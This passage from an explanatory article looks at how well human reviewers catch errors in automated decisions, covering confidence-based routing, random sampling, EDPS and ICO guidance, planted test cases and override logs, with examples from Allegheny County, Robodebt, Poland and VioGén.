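With the default configuration, reviewers would have seen about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coding. With step-by-step reasoning, they would have seen fewer than 2%, although the two configurations were almost equally accurate.

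Part of this contrast comes from how Yorke's software obtained the score. When the model reasons first, the software may read the score before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. A public body could make the same mistake without realising it. The review was hypothetical, so the study does not show how many flagged errors people would have corrected. The human labels are also open to dispute. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge under law and crime, while three configurations labelled it social welfare.

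Sending reviewers the cases on which several configurations disagree would also miss some that need review. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

When only low-confidence decisions are sent to human reviewers, errors from outdated baselines are especially likely to escape review. A confidence score can reflect how clearly a case falls above or below a threshold, but not whether the baseline is still valid. For example, a fraud filter that finds a close match between a payment and last year's spending will release the payment with high confidence, even if the customer's circumstances have since changed.

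In Allegheny County, if the false zeros lowered a child's placement score from 19 to 15, the flag disappeared and the worker could close the case without a supervisor's approval. Cases where the tool had missed the most serious risk therefore received less supervision than they should have.

A random sample of all decisions, including the confident ones, avoids this problem but reliably finds only common faults. If 1% of a system's decisions rest on a wrong baseline, a reviewer who checks 200 random cases has a 13% chance of seeing none of those decisions.

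### What regulators recommend

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not in itself improve decisions. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues:

- the system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override its decisions;
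- the reviewer has access to the information needed to understand and evaluate those decisions;
- the reviewer has the real authority to override them when appropriate;
- the reviewer's intentions fit the role, which means actively trying to make decisions fair and prevent harm.

These conditions are necessary, but they haven't been tested as a procedure, and the EDPS illustrates them mainly with failures. In Poland, advisers at job centres were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers forbade overrides. In the Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check debt notices had targets for the number they issued, and many approved notices without a proper review. A call worker in Allegheny County, by contrast, had access to the records and could close even a flagged case with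 a supervisor's approval.

The EDPS also wants external auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the officers might be catching every error, but if it is wrong in 20%, they are catching at most a quarter.

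Planted test cases can measure detection more directly. Airports insert fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell the screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. A shop could plant 30 refund decisions based on an outdated limit. If its reviewers caught 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 47% and 83%, which is imprecise but more informative than an agreement rate. The shop would have to make sure no planted decision reached a real customer.

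The ICO also says reviewers should have suitable training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It expects organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. The reasons matter because most overrides may be mistaken. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong and people reject right and wrong ones at the rates in *Misplaced Trust*. In 1,000 cases, they would correctly reject about 14 recommendations and mistakenly reject about 90. Someone who only counted the overrides would learn little about the system. But if reviewers had written in several entries that the family's file contained earlier reports and the score didn't seem to reflect them, someone reading the log would have grounds to check the database queries.

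In that example, reviewers would also accept 36 wrong recommendations, and none of these would appear in a log of overrides. The organisation would need planted cases or a random sample to estimate how many errors its reviewers let through.
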